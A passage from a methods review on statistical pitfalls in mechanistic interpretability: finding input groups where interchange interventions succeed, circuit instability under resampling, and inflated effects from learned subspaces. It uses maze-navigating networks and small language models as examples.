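Strata reveal a weakness only if the researcher has thought of the right variable. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, work in the opposite direction. They first find a group of inputs on which the interventions succeed and then look for what these inputs have in common. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
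2. Find activations that seem to carry the variable in the hypothesis.
3. Test every two inputs in both directions, and connect them if both swaps give the predicted answer. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict from an input's features whether it belongs to the group, and test this on new inputs.

One of their tests uses the same kind of task as Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists of who loves what, with the hypothesis that the model finds an answer by its position in a list of ten. Only 24% of the possible connections existed. The well-connected group consisted mostly of prompts that asked about the first three items or the last one, which agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' result. On new prompts, a rule based on position alone picked out a group with an accuracy of 90%. A classifier that used the model's internal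 features reached 98%.

A failure can also point to a variable missing from the hypothesis. Li and colleagues trained a small model to output "true" if conditions A and B both hold, or if C holds. They looked for activations that carry this output and found a place where the interchange accuracy was about 78%. The procedure divided the inputs into those where A and B both hold and those where they don't. In the second group, the output depends only on C, and the activations there carried C. The hypothesis needed a separate variable for "A and B".

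Accuracy was high within both groups, but the result is less informative for the group where A and B both hold. The output there is true whatever C is, so every swap within the group predicts "true" and a patch with no effect would also succeed. The same problem appears in a test on the languages of cities, where a learned subspace had an overall accuracy of only 14.3%. The procedure found groups of mostly English-speaking and mostly Spanish-speaking cities with accuracies of about 98%, but replacing one English-speaking city with another shouldn't change the language. Li and colleagues rightly treat these groups as evidence that the subspace doesn't carry language in general.

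For mazes, the researcher should leave out pairs with an unchanged answer before looking for groups. The method takes little compute, since a hundred mazes make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 runs if each pair is patched in both directions. It might show that a supposed value map works only when the route is short or the goal is near the top right corner. Li and colleagues didn't test the method on mazes, and they warn that large groups may be hard to find when a hypothesis has several interacting variables.

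The search for a well-connected group also finds patterns in noise. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each combination of two mazes passes or fails. There are about $1.9 \times 10^{12}$ ways to choose nine mazes from 100, and all 36 combinations within a given nine pass with probability $2^{-36}$. The expected number of perfect groups of nine is therefore about 28. Finding a group of nine with 100% accuracy in such a sample would not be evidence of a real pattern, so the fourth step, with its new inputs, is essential.

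### Which channels the sample selects

Researchers also use pairs to decide which channels to patch, and they may choose different channels if they sample different mazes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this problem for *circuits*, the subsets of a network's connections that account for a particular behaviour. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of each connection separately for every pair of inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across pairs was often close to half the mean.

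A single minimal pair can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of a component's effect, but averaging over more pairs soon makes the estimate reliable. With a standard deviation of half the mean, 100 independent pairs give a standard error of 5% of the mean. A common shortcut that estimates effects from gradients is less reliable, because its standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The final step, choosing a circuit, adds further instability because a small change in an average can move a connection across the cutoff for inclusion.

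Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with the bootstrap, found a circuit each time, and compared the circuits by their overlap:

$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in at least one}}.$$

The average overlap across three language models and three tasks was 0.561 with resampled datasets. It was 0.790 with new datasets from the same source. The higher overlap with new datasets is surprising, since a new dataset of the same size should vary about as much as a resampled one. The researchers take it as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections, but the comparison may depend on how they built the datasets.

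They recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest an overlap above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This would be a strict standard for the 11 channels that follow the cheese. If two samples of mazes each yielded 11 channels, with nine in common, the overlap would be 9/13, or 0.69. Ten in common would give 0.83. Mini and colleagues chose their channels by looking at them, so there is no automatic selection to repeat, but a researcher who ranks channels by effect could run this check by resampling layouts.

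Several channels may carry the same information, so different samples can select different but equally good sets. A low overlap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the selected channels are wrong. All the samples can also share an error, which a high overlap wouldn't reveal. In one model, changing how the method replaced activations and combined their effects reduced the overlap to 0.086 for one task on the same data. Resampling mazes can't reveal this dependence on the method. The study also covers only language models, where a method chooses among far more connections than the 128 channels of a layer in the mouse network.

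### Subspaces learned from the pairs

Distributed alignment search and other methods that learn what to swap use the pairs for both training and testing, and the two uses need different layouts. The layer of the mouse network that Mini and colleagues patched has 32,768 activations, so even a single learned direction has 32,768 adjustable weights, more than the 28,392 pairs of goals in one layout. A direction trained on half of those pairs could fit peculiarities of that layout, and testing on the other half wouldn't reveal the problem.

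A split by layout keeps all pairs from one layout and its near-copies on the same side. If the researcher also chooses the layer or subspace size by accuracy, that choice needs a third set of layouts. Zhang and Lu split 80 scenes this way, using 48 to choose where to patch and 32 to check the choice. (They copied whole activation vectors at single tokens instead of learning a subspace, but the problem is the same.) On the first set, they tried 32 combinations of layer and text position. The best raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.040 more than a control patch did (95% interval 0.011 to 0.070).

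On the new scenes, the difference was 0.036, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.079. The effect barely shrank, so the wider interval may just reflect the smaller number of scenes. But the effect was already tiny, since a difference of 0.04 multiplies a probability by only 1.04. The patch corrected none of 17 wrong answers, yet a researcher who had stopped after the first set could have reported a significant result.

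Learned subspaces have another problem that new layouts don't solve. They can change the output more than a whole-layer swap does. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a simple decomposition. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source's activations and the base's, and let $w$ be the gradient of an output score, such as the log odds of going east instead of north. For small changes, swapping everything alters the score by $w\cdot\Delta$. If $\Delta_P$ is the learned part and $\Delta_R$ is the rest, then

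$$w\cdot\Delta = w\cdot\Delta_P + w\cdot\Delta_R.$$

Suppose the whole swap changes the score by 1 and the learned part changes it by 3. The rest must then change it by −2, so the two parts partly cancel in the source run. The learned swap copies the push to the east but leaves out the activations that normally counteract it, so it produces an effect the source run never had.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found many such effects in language models. On movie reviews, one learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training tends to produce such directions. When they changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that the excess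 comes largely from the training, not the network.

Inside the network, learned directions also had effects at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Steering the mouse with a learned direction at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the network normally computes the route there. The researcher should first check that swapping the whole state there has an effect.

How to compare a learned subspace with a whole-layer swap depends on the maze pair. When the mazes differ only in the goal, the predicted answer is always the source's own, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, and the researcher can compare how far each swap moves the log odds. Accuracy is too coarse for this because it counts every shift that changes the answer equally, whatever its size. When the base, source and predicted answers all differ, a whole-layer swap scores zero. A learned subspace that carries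 only the value map should score much higher on these pairs, and the higher score is not a sign of inflation.

According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues noted in 2025 that a learned linear map can reach a higher interchange accuracy than the network's own accuracy, and suggested that the map may also learn the task. As a control, the researcher can train a subspace of the same size on the same pairs in a network with random weights, then test it on the same new layouts. An untrained network doesn't plan routes, so any accuracy above the floor set by unchanged pairs comes from training the subspace.

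For the untrained-network control, the expected answers must come from the hypothesised algorithm. Methods like Muratore and Mathis's take them from the network itself, so an untrained network could score well by reproducing its own meaningless outputs. A random subspace in the trained network takes less compute to test and gives a good estimate of the floor, but because the subspace itself isn't trained, it can't show how much of the task a trained subspace has learned.
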